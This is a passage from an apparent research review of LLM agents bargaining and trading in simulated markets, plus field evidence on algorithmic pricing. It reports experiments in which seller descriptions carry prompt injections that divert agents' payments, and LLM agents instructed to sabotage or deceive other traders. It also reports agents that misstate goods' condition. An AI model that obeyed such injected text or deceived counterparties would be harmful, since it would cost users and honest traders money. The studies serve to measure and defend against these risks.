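Zhu and colleagues estimated the cost of using a weak agent by having DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models, bargain with itself, and then replacing one side with GPT-3.5 or one of two small Qwen models. The weak buyers paid 1–2% more. The weak sellers received 9.5% less on average, and GPT-3.5 received 14% less. These percentages refer to the sale price, so the percentage loss in profit is larger. If an item costs the seller $80 and normally sells for $100, a 9.5% lower price cuts the profit from $20 to $10.50.

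The estimates rest on only the 39 negotiations that all seven pairings completed. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so the most expensive properties strongly influence the percentages. A separate comparison of six sizes of Qwen2.5 models supports the same conclusion, since the larger models generally got better deals in both roles.

In the 2025 study, the seller's model mattered much more than the buyer's. Against a GPT-3.5 seller, the best and worst buyers' average discounts differed by only 2.6 percentage points. Against a GPT-3.5 buyer, the choice of seller changed the discount by up to 14.9 points. In Project Deal, by contrast, Opus was worth about the same to sellers as to buyers. One possible reason is that only the sellers in the 2025 study knew the item's cost, so a capable seller had more information to work with.

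### Stronger within a family

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The buyer and seller had ten rounds to agree on a quantity of goods and a total payment. Both knew that a unit cost the seller $30 and would retail for $60, but only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low.

The next table shows the buyer's share of the surplus when two OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 and the less capable GPT-5-mini, bargained with copies of themselves and with each other.

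| Seller | Buyer is GPT-5.2 | Buyer is GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 41.9% |

The stronger model did better as buyer and as seller, against either opponent, which fits the results for Opus and Haiku. But how much upgrading helped depended on the opponent. A buyer who switched from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2 gained 10.4 percentage points against the weaker seller but only 2.7 against the stronger one.

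GPT-5.2 also negotiated for more rounds as a seller. It averaged 2.46 rounds and made $931 when selling to GPT-5-mini. With the roles reversed, GPT-5-mini averaged 2.03 rounds and made $680.

### No single ranking across providers

Liang and Xu also matched the three providers' top models against each other. The buyer's shares in those matches, and when each model bargained with itself, are shown below. The figure for Qwen3-Max buying from GPT-5.2 is calculated from a reported difference of 7.3 points between that match and the one with the roles swapped.

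| Seller | Buyer is GPT-5.2 | Buyer is Gemini-3-Pro | Buyer is Qwen3-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 54.3% | 59.1% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 43.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.4% | 79.0% | 91.4% |

Liang and Xu describe Gemini-3-Pro as the strongest in mixed pairings, partly because it averaged 66.7% as a buyer against the other two models, compared with about 60% for Qwen3-Max. But this average favours Gemini because it includes buying from Qwen3-Max, the seller that conceded by far the most. When buyers faced the same seller, as in each row of the table, Qwen3-Max took the largest share all three times. It also kept the smallest share as a seller against every buyer, so how well it negotiates depends on its role.

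Liang and Xu conclude that a model's provider can outweigh its capability. Their pairings of models from different providers only partly support this, because each pairing used the providers' best models. The results show that models of similar rank can divide a surplus very unevenly, but they don't directly show a less capable model beating a more capable one. The study also included no Claude models, so it can't be used to predict how Opus would do against another company's agent.

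### The same opponent for everyone

When two models bargain, a good result may reflect one side's skill or the other's weakness. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*. In their test, TERMS-Bench, each of 13 models faced the same simulated opponent in 1,800 price negotiations. A fixed program chose the opponent's prices, and a language model only put them into words.

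In negotiations where a deal was possible, Claude Opus 4.6 took 69.4% of the surplus on average and GPT-4o-mini took 18.9%, counting failed negotiations as zero. A simple program that repeatedly conceded 30% of the remaining distance to its limit took twice as much as GPT-4o-mini. Newer models did not always take more. GPT-5.5 took 60.6%, up from GPT-5.4's 53.1%, but Claude Opus 4.7 took 66.0%, less than Opus 4.6 by more than the margin of error.

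The test supports the view that negotiating skill varies widely, even among models that nearly always reach a deal. A single score can mislead, however, because it averages each model's results as the buyer in half of its negotiations and the seller in the other half. A model like Qwen3-Max, which is strong in one role and weak in the other, could end up with an unremarkable average.

### Deals that are worse than no deal

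A weak agent can also agree to a deal that leaves its owner worse off than no deal. That is a much less disputable baseline for harm than the price a better agent would have got. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the small Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget as a buyer in about 12% of cases and sold below cost in about 8%. The rates for DeepSeek-R1 were 1.7% and 0.5%. In the supply-chain negotiations, the lowest tier of models accepted a loss-making contract 19.2% of the time, while top-tier models never did when they bargained with themselves.

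Liang and Xu attribute most such losses to buyers that agreed to pay more than they could expect to earn from the goods, which can happen even when the seller isn't clever. The seller gains from the error, but it's less clear that it is taking unfair advantage if it doesn't know the buyer has miscalculated.

### A supplier that knows the buyer's limit

Agents of equal capability can still differ in what they know. Huang and colleagues tested this with a supplier and a purchaser who bargained over a price for up to ten rounds, with the supplier proposing first in each round. Their exploitation index is the supplier's share of the surplus,

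I = (p − c)/(m − c)

where p is the agreed price, c is the supplier's cost and m is the most the purchaser would pay. An index of 0.5 is an even split. They used two pairs of values, one with a cost of $40 and a limit of $120 and the other with $70 and $150, so the surplus was always $80.

In the control condition, the supplier knew only its own cost. In the next, it received a vague hint that the purchaser was in a hurry. In the moderate condition, it received confirmation that the purchaser was in a hurry and had no other supplier. In the last, it also learned the purchaser's price limit. The index was highest in this last condition, at 0.56 for the first pair of values and 0.68 for the second. The corresponding prices were $84.80 and $124.40, compared with $80 and $110 for an even split.

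The first peak is barely lopsided. Less information didn't have a consistent effect either. The vague hint slightly lowered the index for one pair of values and raised it for the other. With moderate information and the second pair of values, almost no negotiations ended in agreement, and without an agreement both sides lost the whole $80. The supplier may have asked for too much because it knew that the purchaser was desperate but not how much the purchaser could pay, although the results don't establish this.

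Each condition had only three runs, so one unusual negotiation could change the results. Huang and colleagues also note that their data don't show which group of runs in their chart of agreements belongs to which condition, which makes the collapse hard to check.

Another difficulty is that the paper's formal definition of exploitation requires the informed agent to gain while collective welfare falls. If welfare means the total surplus, a price of $124.40 doesn't qualify, because it only moves money from one side to the other. The failed negotiations don't qualify either, because the supplier gained nothing. The index measures how lopsided the split is, and a lopsided split was not far from what the supplier was instructed to seek, which was the highest price it could get.

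Zhu and colleagues told their buyer agents not to reveal their budgets unless necessary, but many revealed them when a seller agent asked. If the budget was above the retail price, some sellers then raised their offers towards it, and some buyers paid more than the listed price.

### Knowing what the other side wants

The main evidence against an information advantage comes from *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026). In the study, agents negotiated a car sale with ten terms, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty. Each agent had private weights that set how much each term mattered to it. In some conditions, one or both agents also received a ranked list of the other's priorities.

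When a deal has several terms, the two sides can trade one for another. Suppose the buyer cares most about an extended warranty and the seller cares most about the price. A seller who knows this can offer the warranty in return for a higher price, and both may gain. The table shows how well the agents did, on a scale where 0 is the worst result an agent would accept and 1 is its ideal.

| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's result | Seller's result | No deal |
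|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted raised the buyer's average outcome by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. With 100 negotiations per condition, the buyer's gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but the seller's loss might be. If these averages leave out failed negotiations, as they do in the study's second experiment, even the buyer's gain is doubtful. If failures were counted as zero, informing the seller would leave the buyer's average at about 0.56 and lower the seller's from 0.39 to 0.31.

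The informed agents' written reasoning identified the other side's priorities early and mostly correctly. But sellers tended to move towards what the buyer wanted without asking for anything in return. When a seller gave up its preferred car model or interior, the final price was nearly the same as when the buyer gave way. The first price named was a much better predictor of the final price than how much either side cared about price.

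Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents to write down, before every offer, what they would give and what they wanted in return. This made individual offers look more strategic, but with informed agents the share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals were no more efficient.

TERMS-Bench helps explain why information about an opponent only sometimes improves a model's results. In one variant, Zhang and colleagues gave each model the exact probabilities of the opponent's possible limits, levels of urgency and attitudes, based on the negotiation so far. For Claude Opus 4.7, this closed only 1% of the gap between its results and those of a near-optimal strategy. When they instead told it the opponent's true limit, urgency and attitude, the gap disappeared. GPT-4o-mini gained almost nothing from either kind of information.

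Knowing the other side's limit gives an agent a number to aim for, the advantage the supplier had in Huang and colleagues' experiment. Probabilities and priorities are useful only to an agent that can plan around them. More capable models may therefore gain more from the same leaked limit, so unequal knowledge could add to the advantage they already have from skill.

### Bargaining from a strong position

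In the Nash bargaining solution, a party with a better outside option gets a larger share. Language models don't reliably behave this way. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) simulated the sale of a house for which the seller would accept as little as $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. People who negotiated the same sale typically settled in the middle, at $230,000. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini typically settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer the entire surplus even though the same model played both sides.

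The researchers then described one side as strong, with a good alternative and little time pressure, or as weak. These are the median prices from negotiations in natural language, with details of the house and its neighbourhood:

| Model | Strong seller | Weak seller | Strong buyer | Weak buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | $232,500 | $232,500 | $230,000 | $233,800 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $235,000 | $235,000 | $235,000 | $235,000 |
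| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | $225,000 | $225,000 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $235,000 | $235,000 | $233,800 |

If the models had used their positions, strong sellers would have got higher prices than weak ones, and strong buyers would have paid less than weak ones. Only GPT-4.1-mini's results for buyers fit this pattern. With o4-mini, a weak seller got $8,700 more than a strong one.

Shah and colleagues conclude that better models don't negotiate better, but they tested four small OpenAI models, each bargaining only with itself, so their results can't show whether a stronger model would beat a weaker one. The predictions are also less certain than they seem. A good alternative normally raises the lowest price a seller will accept. If the scenarios left both sides' price limits unchanged, it isn't obvious how much a rational seller should respond to a better alternative.

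The models in the supply-chain study did respond to their bargaining position when it was given as a number. Liang and Xu told both agents how much each would lose by waiting, expressed as a discount factor. With a factor of 0.9, a dollar agreed one round later counts as 90 cents. Buyers got 70.9% of the surplus when their factor was 0.9 and the seller's was 0.4, and 40.2% when the factors were reversed. In theory, they should have got about 91% and 13%. The buyers' share changed in the predicted direction between the two cases but by less than half the predicted amount, which protected the weaker side.

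### Why the results differ

A stronger model's advantage is clearest when agents from the same model family bargain over a single price. One side can gain only what the other loses in such a deal, so an agent can do well by opening high and conceding slowly. Agents negotiating over ten terms can also gain by finding trades between them, which the models in the car experiment did poorly.

The model family could also explain part of that result. In the main runs of the car experiment, Qwen3-235B played both buyer and seller, and the sellers made concessions without getting anything in return. In the supply-chain study, the Qwen models also gave buyers the largest share when they bargained with themselves. Cosentino and colleagues repeated their experiments with DeepSeek-R1, but a family effect would be easier to detect if the buyer and seller used different models.

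Even so, a model family's behavior in one study may not carry over to another. When GPT-4o-mini played both buyer and seller in the supply-chain study, the seller kept about 60% of the surplus, excluding deals in which one side lost money. In the house sale, it sold at the lowest acceptable price and kept none of the surplus. Among the nine models that haggled over consumer goods, it made the highest profit per sale but lost many deals. The model was the same in all three studies, so the prompts, goods or negotiation rules must account for much of the difference. This makes it risky to predict from any one of these experiments who will gain when people delegate bargaining to such agents.

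## Can market rules and training protect the weaker agents?

Agents that haggle in private have only their own skill to rely on, but a marketplace has an operator who decides which sellers a buyer sees, when offers arrive and what happens to traders who cheat. Developers can also train agents to avoid behaviour that damages the market. Researchers have tried both kinds of protection in simulated markets with many language-model agents. Most measured whether trade continued and how much it produced in total, and fewer checked who received the gains.

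### From search to payment

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft, where the agents of 100 customers dealt with the agents of 300 businesses. The businesses were Mexican restaurants in one version and building contractors in another. A customer's agent searches a catalogue, exchanges messages with businesses, receives order proposals and pays for the one it chooses.

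Each customer wants one to three items and one or two amenities, such as parking. An order that lacks any of these is worth nothing, and a complete one is worth twice the items' average price. If the items cost $20 on average, a complete order is worth $40. A customer who wants parking and pays $18 gains $22 if the order is complete, but loses the $18 if it comes without parking.

Ideally, every customer buys from the cheapest business that meets all their requirements. When Bansal and colleagues gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 came very close to this ideal. The paper reports the same for Gemini-2.5-Flash, while Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a summary of the same study, names GPT-5 and two Claude models instead. Agents that had to search on their own did worse, but the leading commercial models still beat a simple rule of buying from the cheapest business with the right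 menu.

Seeing more businesses made customers worse off. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4, which often contacted businesses that didn't sell what the customer wanted. An operator could protect customers by showing only a few good matches, but businesses just below the cut-off would lose any chance of a sale.

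### Why accepting the first offer rewards speed

In a separate test, the agents accepted the first proposal they received 60–100% of the time and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gives a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, but that range is imprecise. In the contractor market, GPT-4.1 agents chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13%, a ratio of only 4.5. The published percentages are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 choices per model, so one more choice of a third proposal could greatly change a ratio.

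Suppose a customer values a meal at $40 and two restaurants can each provide it at a cost of $12. One immediately offers it for $25, and the other offers it for $18 a minute later. The customer gains $22 if their agent compares the offers and picks the cheaper one, but only $15 if it takes the first. In the second case, the slower restaurant loses the sale despite its better offer, so it has no reason to keep its price low.

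If both restaurants charge $25 and nine out of ten agents accept the first offer, the restaurant that replies first earns an average of $11.70 per customer and the other earns $1.30. A restaurant would then do better to invest in faster software than in better food.

The test shows that agents tend to accept the first proposal they receive, but not how much customers lose as a result. In a related test of search rankings, Bansal and colleagues used three identical businesses. If the proposals were also equally good, the customer lost nothing by accepting the first one. The researchers suspect that the habit is part of why customers do worse when search results are longer, because an agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to receive a bad offer first.

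An operator could hold all proposals for a minute, then show them together, although Bansal and colleagues didn't test this rule. Their ranking test gives some reason for optimism, since GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash chose the three businesses about equally often, wherever they appeared in the list. The operator should still randomize the order, because *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit of AI shopping agents, found a strong bias towards the first option. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of booking agents, draws conclusions about a model's preferences only if the model passes a check for such effects.

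### Misleading descriptions

Bansal and colleagues also let businesses put misleading text in their descriptions: fake credentials, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors, and two strengths of prompt injection, which is text that imitates an instruction to the agent reading it. None of these had much effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini-2.5-Flash was mostly resistant, but the stronger injection worked on it in the restaurant market. With GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B, injections often diverted every payment to the manipulative business. Fake credentials and reviews also worked on GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B.

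The manipulative business gains at the expense of its honest rivals, and customers may pay for orders that don't meet their needs. The experimenters wrote the misleading text, so this exploitation isn't emergent. The customers' only protection was the model behind their agent, so those with weaker models were the most exposed. Nobody revised the tactics after they failed against Sonnet 4.5, so its resistance is less reassuring than it looks.

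### Training firms to avoid a price war

Karten, Crow and Jin (2026), in *Agent Bazaar*, call agents economically aligned if they help keep a market stable and protect people from exploitation and fraud. In the Crash, their test of stability, five firms sell the same good to about 30 customers a day. Each customer compares one, three or five firms and buys from the cheapest. Each unit costs a firm $1, and the firm also pays $2 a day in overheads and a daily tax of 5% on its cash, which makes it hard to build a reserve. A firm that starts with $500 and sells everything at cost goes bankrupt after 51 days.

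When customers compared three firms, the results over 365 simulated days depended on the model:

| Model running the firms | Firms that went bankrupt | Final price as a multiple of unit cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 3.42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 67% | 3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1.94 |

The Gemini firms undercut one another until most had failed, and the survivor then raised its price. Customers benefited during the price war but overpaid afterwards.

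Karten and colleagues first tried instructing some firms to keep their prices above cost whatever their rivals did. When each customer saw only one firm, giving this instruction to three of the five firms reduced bankruptcies to 20% or less. When customers compared three firms, more than 80% of the Gemini and GPT firms still failed, and GPT 5.4 firms failed more often than when no firm had the instruction. When customers could compare all five, at least 65% of firms failed even if every firm had the instruction. Easy price comparison, which normally protects buyers, made this market less stable.

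Karten and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to play the stabilizing firm. Its untrained rivals survived 68% of the time, whereas none had survived before. But the training runs lasted 32 days instead of 365, and the rivals were fixed copies of the original model. The researchers acknowledge they haven't tested the trained firms against rivals that keep adapting.

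Whether customers gained from the training depends on the baseline. Prices settled near $2, much less than the surviving Gemini monopolist charged. But if five firms shared 30 customers equally, each would need to charge only about $1.33 to cover the unit cost and overheads, before the tax on cash.

Karten and colleagues rate each model by an Economic Alignment Score, the average of stability, resistance to fraud, welfare and profit. The trained model scored 0.79, compared with 0.60 for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.38 for GPT 5.4. However, the welfare component is the market's survival rate, and the score does not measure customers' gains from low prices or how evenly firms share profits. A cartel that kept prices high and steady could do well on three of the four components.

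### Sellers with many names

The second test in *Agent Bazaar*, the Lemon Market, concerns fraud. Twelve sellers offer used cars to 12 buyers, and a single deceiver controls up to nine of the seller accounts. All the deceiver's cars are in poor condition, but it advertises them as better. A poor car is worth $5,000 to a buyer, so a buyer who pays $30,000 for one loses $25,000. Buyers rate the sellers after each purchase. When a fake account's rating falls below 0.3, the deceiver replaces it with a new account that starts at 0.8. A lower starting rating would make replacing accounts less profitable, but it would also put honest newcomers at a disadvantage.

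When the deceiver had nine of the 12 accounts, it received 10–17% of all revenue. The buyers had become cautious, making about six bids per round instead of the ten they made with three fake accounts. Telling the buyers to compare each car's price, description and seller rating cut the deceiver's share by about 30% when it had six accounts. Buyers went from large losses to nearly breaking even.

Training raised the rate at which a buyer detected fake sellers from 88% to 92%. This may not be a real improvement, because the rate moved between 87% and 95% during training. More impressively, detection stayed this high while the number of fake accounts rose from three to about seven, although the deceiver never learned from its failures.

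A platform usually can't check every description. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yu, 2026) proposes a reputation penalty based only on customers' complaints, some of which are mistaken. The platform commits to the penalty before the seller chooses how honest to be. In Yu's simulations, the penalty improved buyers' welfare considerably compared with leaving a lying seller unpunished, and it didn't affect honest sellers. Commitment helped the stronger party in some earlier bargaining models, but here it protects the buyers.

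In *BazaarBench* (2026), a simulated marketplace for second-hand goods, 15% of the tested sellers' deals involved missing goods or an overstated condition when agents received ordinary instructions. With adversarial instructions, the share was 33% overall and 55% for GPT-5.4. Average weekly earnings also rose from $20 to $33, so on these averages a penalty would have to exceed $13 a week per seller to outweigh the gain from cheating. Agents could cause these problems through actions that the platform accepted, so a completed sale did not show that the seller had been honest.

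### Eight sets of rules for self-interested traders

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compares several protections in the same barter market. The market has 18 agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3 and instructed to care only about their own utility. Each agent can produce one of three goods and needs the other two. An agent loses 1 point for each unit it makes and gains 3 for each unit it receives of a good it needs, so making two units and swapping them for two it needs earns a net 4 points. An agent can also take its partner's goods and deliver nothing.

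After 50 rounds, Ng and Shen began adding simple programs that always cheated. By round 151, these made up 16 of the 34 traders. The last column gives the honest agents' average utility, summed over 200 rounds.

| Rule | How it works | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral program carries out trades that both sides hand over to it | 1,556 |
| Network rewiring | Agents cut links to cheats and request new partners | 1,352 |
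| Governance | A monitor warns, fines and suspends offenders | 1,288 |
| No formal rule | Agents can only exchange messages | 1,209 |
| Contracting | Agents sign contracts with a penalty for breach | 1,130 |
| Global reputation | Everyone sees a trust score for each agent | 1,105 |
| Judicial complaints | Victims pay a fee to file a complaint | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | Agents give up utility to punish others | 685 |

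Four of the seven rules did worse than having none. Contracts took so many steps that agents completed only 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 without a formal rule. Ng and Shen think that sanctions failed because each agent left the cost of punishment to others. Trade in their market didn't collapse without formal rules, although they begin from the premise that trade among self-interested agents does. With messages alone, honest agents' utility fell only from 318 in the first 50 rounds to 283 in the last 50, when nearly half the traders were cheats.

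Mediation prevents cheating when both sides hand the trade over to the mediator. The simulated mediator does this for free. A real one would probably have to hold the goods or money until both sides had delivered, and might charge for the service.

Mediation produced the highest average utility but a less equal distribution than governance, with a Gini coefficient of 0.221 compared with 0.068. Multiplying the average by one minus the Gini coefficient gives the expected utility of the poorer of two agents drawn at random, which is about 1,212 under mediation and 1,200 under governance. By this measure, mediation's advantage over governance shrinks from 268 points to about 12.

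### Attackers that improve

Ng and Shen also tested mediation against attackers more sophisticated than the simple cheats. They instructed DeepSeek-V3 to sabotage the market and rewrote the instructions five times to make the attack more effective. In the strongest version, the attackers sent private messages that mentioned real trades and added uncheckable claims about a partner's motives. They also made attractive offers they never intended to honor.

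This attack reduced honest agents' utility by 13.3%, to 1,350. Mediation survived in the sense that trade continued and honest agents still gained from the market. But Ng and Shen ran each condition only once, and the first version of the attack had raised honest agents' utility by 14%. They suggest that those attackers accidentally provided extra trading opportunities. Results may also vary this much from run to run, in which case the 13.3% drop isn't clearly due to the better attack.

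Ng and Shen define a robust mechanism as one that keeps honest agents' utility positive, relative to a market without the mechanism under the same attack. They report no such comparison for the sophisticated attacks, so it isn't clear how much of the resilience came from mediation. The attackers also used the same model as the honest traders, so the experiment doesn't show whether mediation would protect weak agents from more capable ones.

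### Who gets the work

Protection against cheating does little to help an agent that nobody hires. *When Agent Markets Arrive* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) studies access to work in Diagon, a simulated labour market of 25 agents with different skills, drawn from five model families. In each round, every agent receives two tasks and must offer them to the others, who submit sealed bids. The agent that posted a task chooses the winner, inspects the finished work and decides whether to pay the full price or as little as half.

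Nobody assigned roles, but some model families became mainly contractors and others mainly employers. Agents also traded in both directions with the same partners much more often than expected by chance. In the first version of the study, from April 2026, a few agents won a disproportionate share of the contracts. The Gini coefficient for contracts was 0.39, compared with 0.28 when agents did their own tasks. But wealth was more equal with trade, with a Gini coefficient of 0.33 instead of 0.42, and about a third of the agents in the poorest quarter after six rounds had left it by round 24.

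The study's April version, based on three main runs, reports that trade became more concentrated over time, but the July revision, based on ten runs, reports that it became less concentrated. *Strategic Self-Improvement for Competitive Agents in AI Labour Markets* (2025) reports rapid monopolization in a different simulation, so concentration may depend on how the market works.

The clearest harm in Diagon is underpayment. In the July version, agents paid less than the full agreed price for 14% of adequate work. Each agent's payment record was visible to others, and agents with better records tended to end up richer (a correlation of 0.44). Liu and colleagues think this shows that reputation marginalizes bad payers, but the correlation could also arise because some model families were better at both judging work and making money.

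When each agent's model family was revealed, trade between families fell sharply, and quality and wealth didn't improve. An agent that deals only with its own family has four possible partners instead of 24.

Replacing agents faster considerably lowered both the quality of the work and the agents' wealth. Normally, the poorest agent leaves every six rounds and a copy of the richest takes its place, with the same skills but no reputation. Liu and colleagues also tried replacing three agents every three rounds, six times as fast. Competition may have been too harsh, or too many agents may have lacked a track record, but the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

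### Who is paid for a copy

In Diagon, a copy of a successful agent becomes a new trader with its own account, but a market could treat it differently. Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, simulate three possibilities:

- **New supplier:** The copy owns its skill, takes on tasks and keeps the payment.
- **Licensed capacity:** The copy does the work, but the original agent owns the skill and receives the payment.
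- **Successor:** The copy keeps the payment for its own work and shares the original's duty to complete certain tasks.

Suppose a skilled agent and its copy each complete one task for 1 credit. If the copy counts as a new supplier, each earns 1 credit. If it counts as licensed capacity, the original agent earns 2 credits and the copy earns nothing. In the simulation, the same tasks took the same steps and time under all three rules, so the rule alone determined who was paid. Gurney and Morstatter don't claim to show which rule is more efficient or what incentives it would create. But licensing could let the owner of the best agent collect the income from any number of copies, which would matter to owners of weaker agents.

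### More trade or fairer shares

A market can have reasonable prices and still leave many traders with nothing. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) varies only the trading rule, with the same language-model agents, values and costs throughout. When buyers and sellers bargained in pairs, prices were close to the competitive level, so the trades would mostly pass Wertheimer's test, but many other worthwhile trades never happened.

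Conversely, a rule can leave the total almost unchanged but shift gains from one side to the other. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) reproduces results from a 2011 experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter with human subjects. In that experiment, sellers knew which service a customer needed, much as a mechanic knows more about a car than its owner does. The experimenters varied whether sellers could build a reputation and whether customers could verify which service they had received.

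| Rule | Profit per seller | Profit per customer | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.36 | 1.21 | 14.28 |
| Reputation only | 2.65 | 0.94 | 14.36 |
| Verification only | 1.96 | 2.18 | 16.56 |
| Both | 1.90 | 2.59 | 17.96 |

Reputation alone raised total profit only slightly, but sellers gained and customers lost, which a study that reported only the total would have missed. Verification raised total profit by 16% and moved profit from sellers to customers. When language-model agents with no stated objective played the same game, verification raised the share of customers who traded from 77% to 98.5%, but either side could have gained more from the extra trade.

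## Do the simulated results hold in real markets and road networks?

In real markets and on real roads, researchers can observe people who have money or time at stake. But they can't rerun events with one thing changed, and they rarely see the code that sets a price or picks a route. How well they can check the simulated results therefore depends partly on what the field data include.

### Petrol stations with pricing software

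German petrol stations must report every price change to the authorities in real time, so drivers can find the cheapest station. Rival stations' software can read the same prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) used these records to study what happened after pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017.

Nobody publishes a list of the stations that use such software, so Assad and colleagues looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. In their January 2021 draft, they tracked how often a station changed its price each day, how large the changes were and how quickly it responded to a rival. For each measure, they found the week with the sharpest break. They counted a station as an adopter if the breaks in at least two measures fell within four weeks of each other. Most of these breaks came in mid-2017, which fits when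 the software went on sale.

Stations that buy software may also have better managers or busier locations, which could raise their margins even without the software. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted whether a particular station would adopt the software from the share of its brand's stations that had. They reasoned that a brand's headquarters often helps its stations adopt new technology for reasons unrelated to conditions at any one station.

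Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), summarized a later version of the study in an article of the same name. The estimates changed between the two:

| | 2021 draft | 2023 summary |
|---|---|---|
| Measures used to detect adoption | 3 | 4 |
| Stations counted as adopters | about 30% | about 20% |
| Rise in margin after a station adopted | about 9% | about 15% |
| Rise in margin where all local stations adopted | about 38% | almost 40% |

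The last row covers markets with two stations in the draft, but markets with two or three in the summary. In a webinar hosted by MSI (2024), Ershov gave 30% for the same comparison. The effect has the same direction in every version, so its direction is more certain than its size.

In the draft, margins in two-station markets rose by 3.2 cents per litre, or €1.28 on a 40-litre tank, if both stations adopted the software. Average margins didn't change if only one adopted it, and they didn't change significantly at stations with no competitor in their postcode. The last result is evidence against the simplest innocent explanation, that the software just forecasts costs and demand better, because a station without rivals could use better forecasts too.

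### How closely the stations match the simulation

The German stations resembled the simulated sellers that learned to keep prices high by punishing price cuts. After both stations in a market had adopted the programs, each was more likely to answer the other's price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Margins started to rise only about a year after both had adopted them, which Assad and colleagues take as a sign that the programs had to learn.

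The German evidence matches the simulation less closely than it seems to. The programs in Calvano and colleagues' simulation needed an average of 850,000 rounds to settle. A station that changed its price every ten minutes, day and night, would take about 16 years to complete that many. If the German programs did learn to collude, they must have learned faster or started with some knowledge. Clark and Ershov say that such software trains on historical data before it sets any prices, which could have given it that knowledge.

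The evidence on punishment is also partly circular. The draft counted a quick response to rivals as one sign of adoption, so it isn't surprising that adopters respond quickly. But that wouldn't explain why they became faster at following price cuts but not price increases, so this asymmetry is more informative.

The data don't show which program each station uses. The high margins would be emergent if two stations had separate programs that learned to avoid undercutting each other, but the stations might instead share a supplier whose program takes both stations' interests into account. A brand could also have changed its pricing policy when it introduced the software, in which case the estimated effect of the software would include the effect of the policy. Whatever the cause, drivers paid more than in markets where no station adopted the software.

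Legal cases have not settled the matter. In April 2026, Brazil's competition tribunal approved a settlement with Aprix, a fuel-pricing firm, without finding that anyone had colluded, according to Truth on the Market's *Premium, Regular, or Collusive?* (2026). In June 2026, a proposed class action in California accused several station operators of using Kalibrate's software to keep prices high, as Rico (2026) reports for the Associated Press. No court has yet upheld these allegations.

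### Landlords who share a program

Researchers can test the simulated results on American landlords because they know which landlords use which pricing software. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) traced adoption through industry surveys, press releases and social media profiles, and matched it to rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, about a quarter of the apartment buildings in their data used pricing software. Two suppliers, RealPage and Rainmaker, dominated the market until December 2017, when RealPage bought Rainmaker's program. After that, more than 95% of adopters were RealPage customers, although the two programs continued to run separately.

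During the recession of 2008–2010, buildings with the pricing software charged lower rents than similar buildings without it and filled more of their apartments. In the recovery of 2014–2016, they charged more and had more vacancies. One would expect both patterns if the software simply reacts to the market faster than a human manager.

It is harder to tell whether the software also sets rents as if its users were one company. Suppose a landlord rents out 100 apartments at $1,500 a month, and each costs $500 a month to run. If the landlord raises the rent by $50, five tenants leave. The landlord gains $4,750 a month from those who stay and loses $5,000 from those who leave, for a net loss of $250. But if two of the five move to a building that uses the same program and also earns $1,000 a month per tenant, the two landlords together gain $1,750. A program that maximizes their joint profit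 will recommend the increase.

Calder-Wang and Kim found that users of a program charged higher rents and had lower occupancy in neighbourhoods where more buildings used the same program. Faster reactions alone would move rents and occupancy in the same direction. But higher costs in those neighbourhoods could produce the same pattern, so they also estimated how tenants in ten cities choose between apartments. They then calculated what landlords' costs would have to be, first assuming that each landlord maximized its own profit, then that users of the same program maximized their joint profit. The joint-profit assumption fitted significantly better for each supplier's customers in the years before RealPage's purchase. They found no significant evidence of coordination between customers of different suppliers.

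The test only compares how well two explanations fit, so both could be wrong. The amount of extra rent is also uncertain. The paper, dated 18 February 2026, estimates that joint pricing added $25 a month to the rent of each of 4.2 million apartments. That comes to $1.26 billion a year, although the paper gives about $1.5 billion. Slides that Calder-Wang and Kim presented six days later put the increase at $53 a month, which would be about $2.7 billion a year.

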